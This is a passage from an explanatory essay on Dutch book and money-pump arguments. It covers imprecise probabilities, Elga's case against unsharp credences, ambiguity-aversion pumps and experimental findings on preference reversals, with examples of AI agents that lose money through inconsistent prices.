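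If the husband a day later takes the wife's place, the trades and the loss are the same. Christensen concludes that if the first case doesn't show that anyone is irrational, the second doesn't either. This is a problem for him because he accepts updating by Bayes' rule, and the best-known argument for it uses bets made at different times.

Forgetting makes his conclusion more plausible. Another philosopher, W. J. Talbott, pointed out that we know what we had for breakfast today but expect to be much less sure in a year. A bookmaker could profit from that predictable change, but forgetting a breakfast isn't irrational. An AI agent that loses its memory after each episode is in this position every day. If it learns on Monday that a server is safe and no longer knows this on Tuesday, its price for a bet on an outage will rise again without any new evidence.

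Miller replies that the two cases should be accepted or rejected together. He compares them to a fault in computer networks, in which one component sends different values to different parts of the system and no trusted component can correct the error. Bets at a single moment, bets over time and bets between people can all expose the same uncorrected fault, so he sees no principled reason to demand consistency only at a single moment. But he applies this standard to ideally rational agents and doesn't think it is a norm for people.

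If the later episode could read Monday's prices and evidence, learned nothing new, and still chose a different price, forgetting can't explain the change. The agent may have weighed the same evidence differently, as the wife did. But a couple can avoid the loss by agreeing on a price before either of them bets, and the agent can avoid it by using its stored list. The account's owner also loses 30 cents whether or not the agent was rational.

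### When the agent buys low and sells high

An agent that knows little about an event may not have a single price for a bet on it. The statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, gave each bet two prices, the most the agent would pay for it and the least it would sell it for. The agent may refuse to trade at prices between the two. Dragonevskiy restates Walley's condition for avoiding a sure loss, which is that at least one coherent list of prices must have every price between the agent's buying and selling prices for that event.

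An agent can therefore avoid a sure loss by buying below and selling above its stated prices by at least the distance to the nearest coherent prices. In the stock example, that distance was 0.01113. If the model had bought at 0.012 below each stated price and sold at 0.012 above it, the nearest coherent prices would have fallen between its buying and selling prices, and no trader could have been sure of a profit. When the agent has separate buying and selling prices, the trader in the linear program pays the agent's selling price for each ticket it buys and receives the agent's buying price for each ticket it sells.

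An agent that records only one price per event can wrongly conclude that it is open to a Dutch book. Suppose it will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is an outage, and at most 40 cents for one that pays $1 if there isn't. If it would also sell at those prices, a trader could buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1. But if it won't sell either ticket for less than 60 cents, the trader would have to pay at least $1.20 to collect that $1. The 550 points in Lichtenstein's interview raised the same doubt.

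### Bets that are acceptable one at a time

The check also assumes that an agent willing to make each of several bets on its own is willing to make them all together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states this as the Package Principle: if an agent ought to pay *X* for one bet and *Y* for another, it ought to pay *X* + *Y* for both.

An agent that would accept either of two bets may not accept both. With $300, it might pay $200 for either of two tickets, but it can't buy both. It may also dislike risk, and two bets that lose together can be too risky even if each is acceptable alone. Small stakes reduce both problems. An agent that would pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on either side of a question may also refuse to pay $1.02 for the pair, because it can see that the pair loses 2 cents.

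That last agent is safe from anyone who offers the two tickets together, but not from two traders who each offer one. If it has already made both bets, it can tell that it lost because its balance is 2 cents lower. It needs the principle only to draw conclusions from prices at which it never traded. The profits Andrews and Sarkar report come from such prices. Their models stated probabilities but placed no bets, so the figures measure how inconsistent the answers were rather than actual losses.

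### Refusing a sure $5

Wide gaps between buying and selling prices protect an agent from sure losses, but they can make it miss sure gains. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example with two bets. Suppose they concern a coin that may be biased in either direction:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
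| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The agent knows in advance that it will get both offers, one right after the other, with no new evidence in between. It cares only about money. If it has a single probability for heads, it has a reason to refuse the first bet only if that probability is at least 60 percent, and the second only if it is at most 40 percent. The probability can't be both, so the agent will accept at least one of the bets.

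Now suppose the agent says only that the probability of heads is between 10 and 80 percent. The first bet sells a $25 ticket on heads for $15, or 60 cents per dollar of prize, and the second buys the same ticket for $10, or 40 cents per dollar. If the agent buys only at 10 cents or less and sells only at 80 cents or more, it will refuse both bets. Its balance will stay the same, so it will find nothing wrong if it looks only for debits, even though taking both bets would have earned it $5 for certain.

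To find such a loss, the agent has to record the bets it refused. It can then use a linear program to look for a combination of them that would have made money in every outcome. It should count the missed gain as its own mistake only if it knew that the other offers were coming. An agent that refuses the first bet without expecting a second has not turned down a sure $5, because the first bet is no longer available when the second arrives.

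Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities, because he finds no good rule for choosing without them:

- **Permissive rules**, including Walley's, allow the agent to refuse both bets.
- **Strict rules** turn the range into one exact price, for example its midpoint of 45 percent. But if the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, it is hard to see why it would support an exact price.
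- **Narrowing rules** make the agent's beliefs fit its earlier choices, so someone who puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident that it will rain.
- **Rules about plans or sequences** require an agent that refused the first bet to accept the second. Elga objects that refusing the second bet has the same consequences whether or not the agent ever had the first offer.

His objection to plans relies on the same idea as decision-tree separability, which defenders of resolute choice reject. They would let an agent refuse the first bet on the condition that it takes the second, and a record of its past choices makes such a plan easy to follow.

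The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets, because he thought some evidence leaves probabilities indeterminate. Elga admits that he has no further argument against someone who finds this acceptable. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* replies that Elga has not established his case. It is easier to judge whether the agent lost out than whether it was irrational. An agent that cares only about money would rather have had the missing $5, so it did worse by its own standards than it could have.

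### Paying to avoid information

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) describes a case that does leave a debit. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers to bet on known chances. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds them in unknown proportions. For either color, the agent values a ticket that pays $100 if that color is drawn at $50 for the known urn, but at only $40 for the unknown urn.

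Someone draws a ball from each urn and offers to announce whether the colors match. Before the announcement, the agent prefers a ticket on red from the known urn to a ticket on red from the unknown one. If the colors match, the two tickets pay the same. If they differ, the ticket on the known urn wins exactly when the ball from the unknown urn is black, so the agent is choosing between black and red from the unknown urn. An agent that treats the two colors alike will then value the tickets equally, so it can predict that its preference will disappear whichever announcement it hears.

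A trader can make the agent pay for this. The agent holds the ticket on the known urn and owes a $1 fee, which the trader will cancel if the agent swaps tickets after the announcement. The agent knows that it would swap to save the dollar and end up with a ticket it now values at $40. So it pays a second dollar to keep its ticket and skip the announcement. If it had declined every offer, it would have kept the same ticket and paid only $1.

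Elga and Gustafsson prove that a similar reversal occurs even if the agent doesn't treat the two colors alike. They assume that the agent can rank any two options, has transitive rankings, ignores possibilities it has ruled out, and will pay a little for what it prefers. The argument doesn't apply to agents that can't rank the options, which may include those with a range of probabilities, but Gustafsson argues elsewhere that such agents can be money-pumped too.

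Elga and Gustafsson present the result as an answer to Daniel Ellsberg, who suggested in 1961 that ambiguity-averse people don't throw anything away. A resolute agent could still avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to hear the announcement and keep its ticket. They also acknowledge that there are many objections to calling an agent irrational just because someone can exploit it.

In the agent's record, the second dollar could look like an ordinary fee for keeping a ticket. To recognize that dollar as a loss, the agent also has to record that it could have kept the ticket for free and that it paid the dollar only to avoid hearing the announcement.

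## Whether people notice being pumped, and what they change

An agent may overlook a loss that its record lists as an ordinary fee. Experiments give some idea of when people notice such losses and what they do next. Experimenters have most often pumped people by using preference reversals, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. Lichtenstein's student did this in his interview, and Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among gamblers in Las Vegas.

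Suppose Ana would choose a safe bet over a bet with a large prize, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the large-prize bet at $5. As in Lichtenstein's game, a trader can sell her the large-prize bet for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.50. She then has no bet and $1.50 less. Someone with the opposite reversal chooses the large-prize bet but prices the safe one higher, and a trader can pump them too by selling them the safe bet first.

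### Learning from a pump

Economists have studied preference reversals together with this kind of trading since at least *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985). In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through the losing trades. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, according to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007). This was to be expected with the same bets, because they lost money every time they repeated the mistake, but they also avoided reversals with new bets.

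In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), people who had been pumped also became more consistent about hypothetical lotteries whose prizes were experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did so mainly by lowering their prices for the large-prize bets.

People may change their answers even without a real loss. In *Rationality Crossovers*, Cherry and Shogren (2007) taught some participants about money pumps through made-up examples, and these participants' answers changed in the same ways. After either a real or a described pump, people also tended to put lower prices on other lotteries with a small chance of winning, which they priced without comparing them to a safe bet.

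Chu and Chu's participants could not walk away, so they could protect themselves only by changing their answers. Outside a laboratory, people can refuse to trade. Loomes and colleagues suggest that simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, probably protect people from confidence tricks more than consistent preferences do. Such a rule wouldn't help the hosting agent, which loses its money to a provider it already deals with.

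### Six rounds of a market

Loomes and colleagues tested whether people learn the same lesson from ordinary trading. They had 175 students trade two bets in groups of five or seven. The safe bet gave an 81 percent chance of £4, and the large-prize bet gave a 19 percent chance of £18. For each bet, the students took part in six rounds of a buying auction and six rounds of a selling auction. After every round, they learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets.

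| | Usual reversal | Opposite reversal | Students with either, out of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, first round | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, sixth round | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, first round | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, sixth round | 41 | 12 | 53 |

At first, the students wanted on average £1.46 more to sell the large-prize bet than they would pay to buy it. By the sixth round, this gap had shrunk to £0.53. But reversals were as common as before. With selling prices, the usual kind of reversal became slightly less common and the opposite kind became more common.

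People have little reason to notice a reversal in a market like this. Suppose Ana would be content with $3 for the large-prize bet but asks for $5. She sells if the market price is $6 and keeps the bet if it is $2, just as she would if she had asked for $3. Asking for $5 hurts her only when the market price is between $3 and $5, because she then keeps a bet she would rather have sold. Even then, she pays nothing. If the market price is $4, she sees that she still has her bet, which is what she asked for at that price. Nothing in the auction connects her asking price with her choice between the two bets.

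Her mistake also costs her little in most experiments that ask for prices. The experimenter typically draws an offer at random, and the participant sells if the offer is at least as high as her stated price. If every offer from nothing to $9.99 is equally likely, Ana's overpricing changes the outcome a fifth of the time and loses her $1 on average when it does, or about 20 cents per decision. If only one of her 18 decisions is carried out, the expected cost of the mistake is about a cent.

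Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews a similar calculation by the economist Glenn Harrison, who used data from an earlier experiment to estimate that inconsistent answers cost 0.64 cents per decision. Braga objects that the true cost could be several times higher, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. But he doubts that people notice the cost at all. Ana, by contrast, loses $1.50 within minutes, through three trades that she can follow.

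Some market evidence points the other way. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran repeated auctions in which the person with the lowest asking price sold at the second-lowest. Reversals became less lopsided and somewhat less common. Loomes and colleagues suspect that part of this change came from people copying the market price. The second-lowest asking price is below what most of the group asked, so people who move toward it will ask for less next time. They can lower their price more for the large-prize bet, because its plausible values cover a wider range. Reversals could therefore become rarer without anyone noticing a mistake. In Cox and Grether's data, asking prices followed earlier market prices, and Loomes and colleagues used the median price in their auctions to avoid this bias.

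### Keeping score

People may also become more consistent when they see how their bets turn out, even if they win nothing. In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013) paid participants a flat fee and played the bets for one group but not for the other. When the bets were not played, 67 percent of choices favored the safe bet but only 40 percent of prices did. When the bets were played and participants saw the outcomes, the figures were 60 and 50 percent. Berg and colleagues suggest that people used the outcomes to keep score, which gave them a goal.

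They conclude that once people see the outcomes, their answers fit a model of stable preferences with random errors. In an earlier reanalysis, *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) reached the same conclusion about experiments whose payments reward honest answers.

But playing the bets barely reduced reversals, from 41 to 39 percent of answers. The usual kind fell from 34 to 25 percent, while the opposite kind rose from 7 to 14 percent. A trader can exploit both kinds, so the second group was hardly safer than the first. In the model that best fitted the second group's answers, people made errors in 39 percent of their pricing decisions, which is not far from guessing.

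Keeping score may not be the whole explanation, because people can also learn from outcomes before they make any decisions. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman had 42 people watch two bets played ten times each before answering questions about them, while another 35 people answered without watching. Among those who chose the safe bet and priced the two bets differently, 7 of the 26 who had watched reversed, compared with 9 of the 16 who had not. The groups are small, but the difference is in the direction Kim and Hoffman expected. They suggest that people exaggerate the safe bet's 1-in-36 chance of a loss until they see how rarely it happens.

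The people who watched did not necessarily price the bets more sensibly. Those who chose the safe bet asked for $5.16 on average to give it up, although it could never pay more than $4. Some may have misread the form, which would have raised the average, because the researchers recorded a price of $9.99 for anyone who said they would sell a bet at low prices but not at high ones. Still, an agent can evidently remove a conflict between two answers by making one of them worse.

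### Which answer gives way

Ana can end her reversal, and so stop the pump, by pricing the large-prize bet below $3.50, pricing the safe bet above $5, or choosing the large-prize bet over the safe one. She can't tell from the cycle which of her answers was wrong.

People who had been pumped mostly lowered their price for the large-prize bet. In other experiments, people changed different answers. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, asked 55 students to imagine playing bets either once or ten times. Among the pairs that students priced differently, the usual reversal occurred in 52 percent with one play and 29 percent with ten. In a 1982 experiment by Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel, which Braga reviews, people answered a full set of questions, played one of their decisions for real, and answered the questions again.

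| Comparison | Chose the safe bet | Priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining one play, then ten | 60% → 43% | 13% → 24% |
| Before and after playing one decision for real | 60% → 38% | 33% → 29% |
| Without and with seeing the outcomes, for a flat fee | 67% → 60% | 40% → 50% |
| Without and with watching ten plays beforehand | 57% → 71% | 26% → 48% |

Choices and prices moved closer together in every row, but in different ways. After playing one decision for real, people ranked the bets by price much as before but switched many of their choices to the large-prize bet. Pumped people did the opposite. Students who imagined ten plays moved both answers toward each other, and people who watched the bets beforehand favored the safe bet more in both their choices and their prices.

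Loomes and colleagues argue that the price is usually the answer that needs correcting. In their last round, the average student still priced the large-prize bet above its average payout of £3.42, whether buying or selling. Yet most people choosing directly between a lottery and its average payout in cash would take the cash. If Loomes and colleagues are right, the pumped participants made the right correction when they lowered their prices.

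However, choices can be biased too. Braga describes a study in which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people in Israel about two road-safety programs. One would cut deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other to 570 a year for $12 million. When people chose between them, 67 percent picked the first. Other people saw the same programs with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the first program.

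The researchers think this happens because people who have to choose let the more important feature decide, which is easier to justify than an exact trade-off between lives and money. If people choosing between bets let the chance of winning decide in the same way, Ana's preference for the safe bet could be less considered than her price, and she would be correcting the wrong judgment by lowering the price to match.

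### Standing by both answers

Many people change nothing when they learn that their answers conflict. Wedell and Bockenholt cite a 1986 paper by Slovic as finding that most people who saw their reversal and could change either answer kept both. Students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic reminded of their earlier answers also often gave the same pair again.

This seems to conflict with Cherry and Shogren's result, in which made-up examples were enough to change people's answers. The results may differ because their participants learned how a trader would use a reversal, while someone who hears only that two answers conflict may see no harm in it. But Lichtenstein's student followed every trade and still kept his judgments. An experimenter could test this explanation by showing one group the conflict, describing the pump to a second, pumping a third for real money, and then giving all three the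 same chance to revise their answers.

People who keep both answers may also have no single ranking to correct. Braga explains that economists normally assume people rank two bets the same way whether they choose between them or price them. A reversal may show that this assumption is false, not that the person's preferences are circular. If Ana judges bets differently when she prices them, as Lichtenstein and Slovic think people do, she may see nothing wrong with either way of judging, but she would still lose $1.50 to a trader who asked her both questions.

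These experiments support Omohundro's claim that exploited agents have an incentive to repair themselves, but only under favorable conditions. Chu and Chu's participants immediately lost money on trades they had just made, and lost more each time they gave the same answers. The students in the repeated auctions also had an incentive, but it came from missing chances to trade at a good price, and they could recognize those chances only if they already knew what the bets were worth to them. People who stand by both answers after seeing the conflict may reasonably think that nobody is about to pump them. If they are right, changing a judgment they believe in would be worse for them than keeping it.

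### A new preference or only a new price

An agent that stops losing money may not have changed its preferences. Suppose that after the pump, Ana prices the large-prize bet at $3.40 instead of $5. She may now value it less, or she may only have named a price that would stop the trades. If she still thinks the bet is worth $5, her new price exposes her to a different loss, because she would have to sell the bet to anyone who offered $4. Lichtenstein's student gave a similar reason for refusing to lower his price.

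| What Ana did | Her record when the same questions come up | What she does if offered $4 for the large-prize bet without first naming a price |
|---|---|---|
| Came to value the large-prize bet less | Chooses the safe bet, prices the other at $3.40 | Sells |
| Changed only the price she states | Chooses the safe bet, prices the other at $3.40 | Refuses |
| Came to prefer the large-prize bet | Chooses the large-prize bet, prices it at $5 | Refuses |
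| Stopped dealing with the trader | No new entries | Depends on who makes the offer |

The first two rows leave identical entries, so Ana's record can't show whether her preference changed unless she also faces the last question. She should also have answered it before the pump, because people often price a bet above sums they would choose over it, and she might have taken $4 over the bet all along. In that case, lowering her price brings it into line with a preference she already had.

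Cherry and colleagues' results are some evidence that pumped people do more than name a safer price. Their participants also lowered their prices for hypothetical lotteries, where nobody could exploit their answers. Cherry and Shogren found lower prices even for lotteries that had no part in a reversal. But we would also see both results if people had adopted a rule of naming low prices for anything with a small chance of winning. Someone with that rule would sell good lotteries for too little, and checking for reversals would not reveal the mistake.

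The hosting agent faces the same uncertainty if it refuses the provider's next offer to switch from plan A to plan C. It may no longer prefer C, or it may have learned not to trust this provider. It can find out which by comparing the same three plans from a different company, with no fee for switching. If it again picks C over A, B over C and A over B, it has stopped trading with one provider but still has the preferences that cost it $60.
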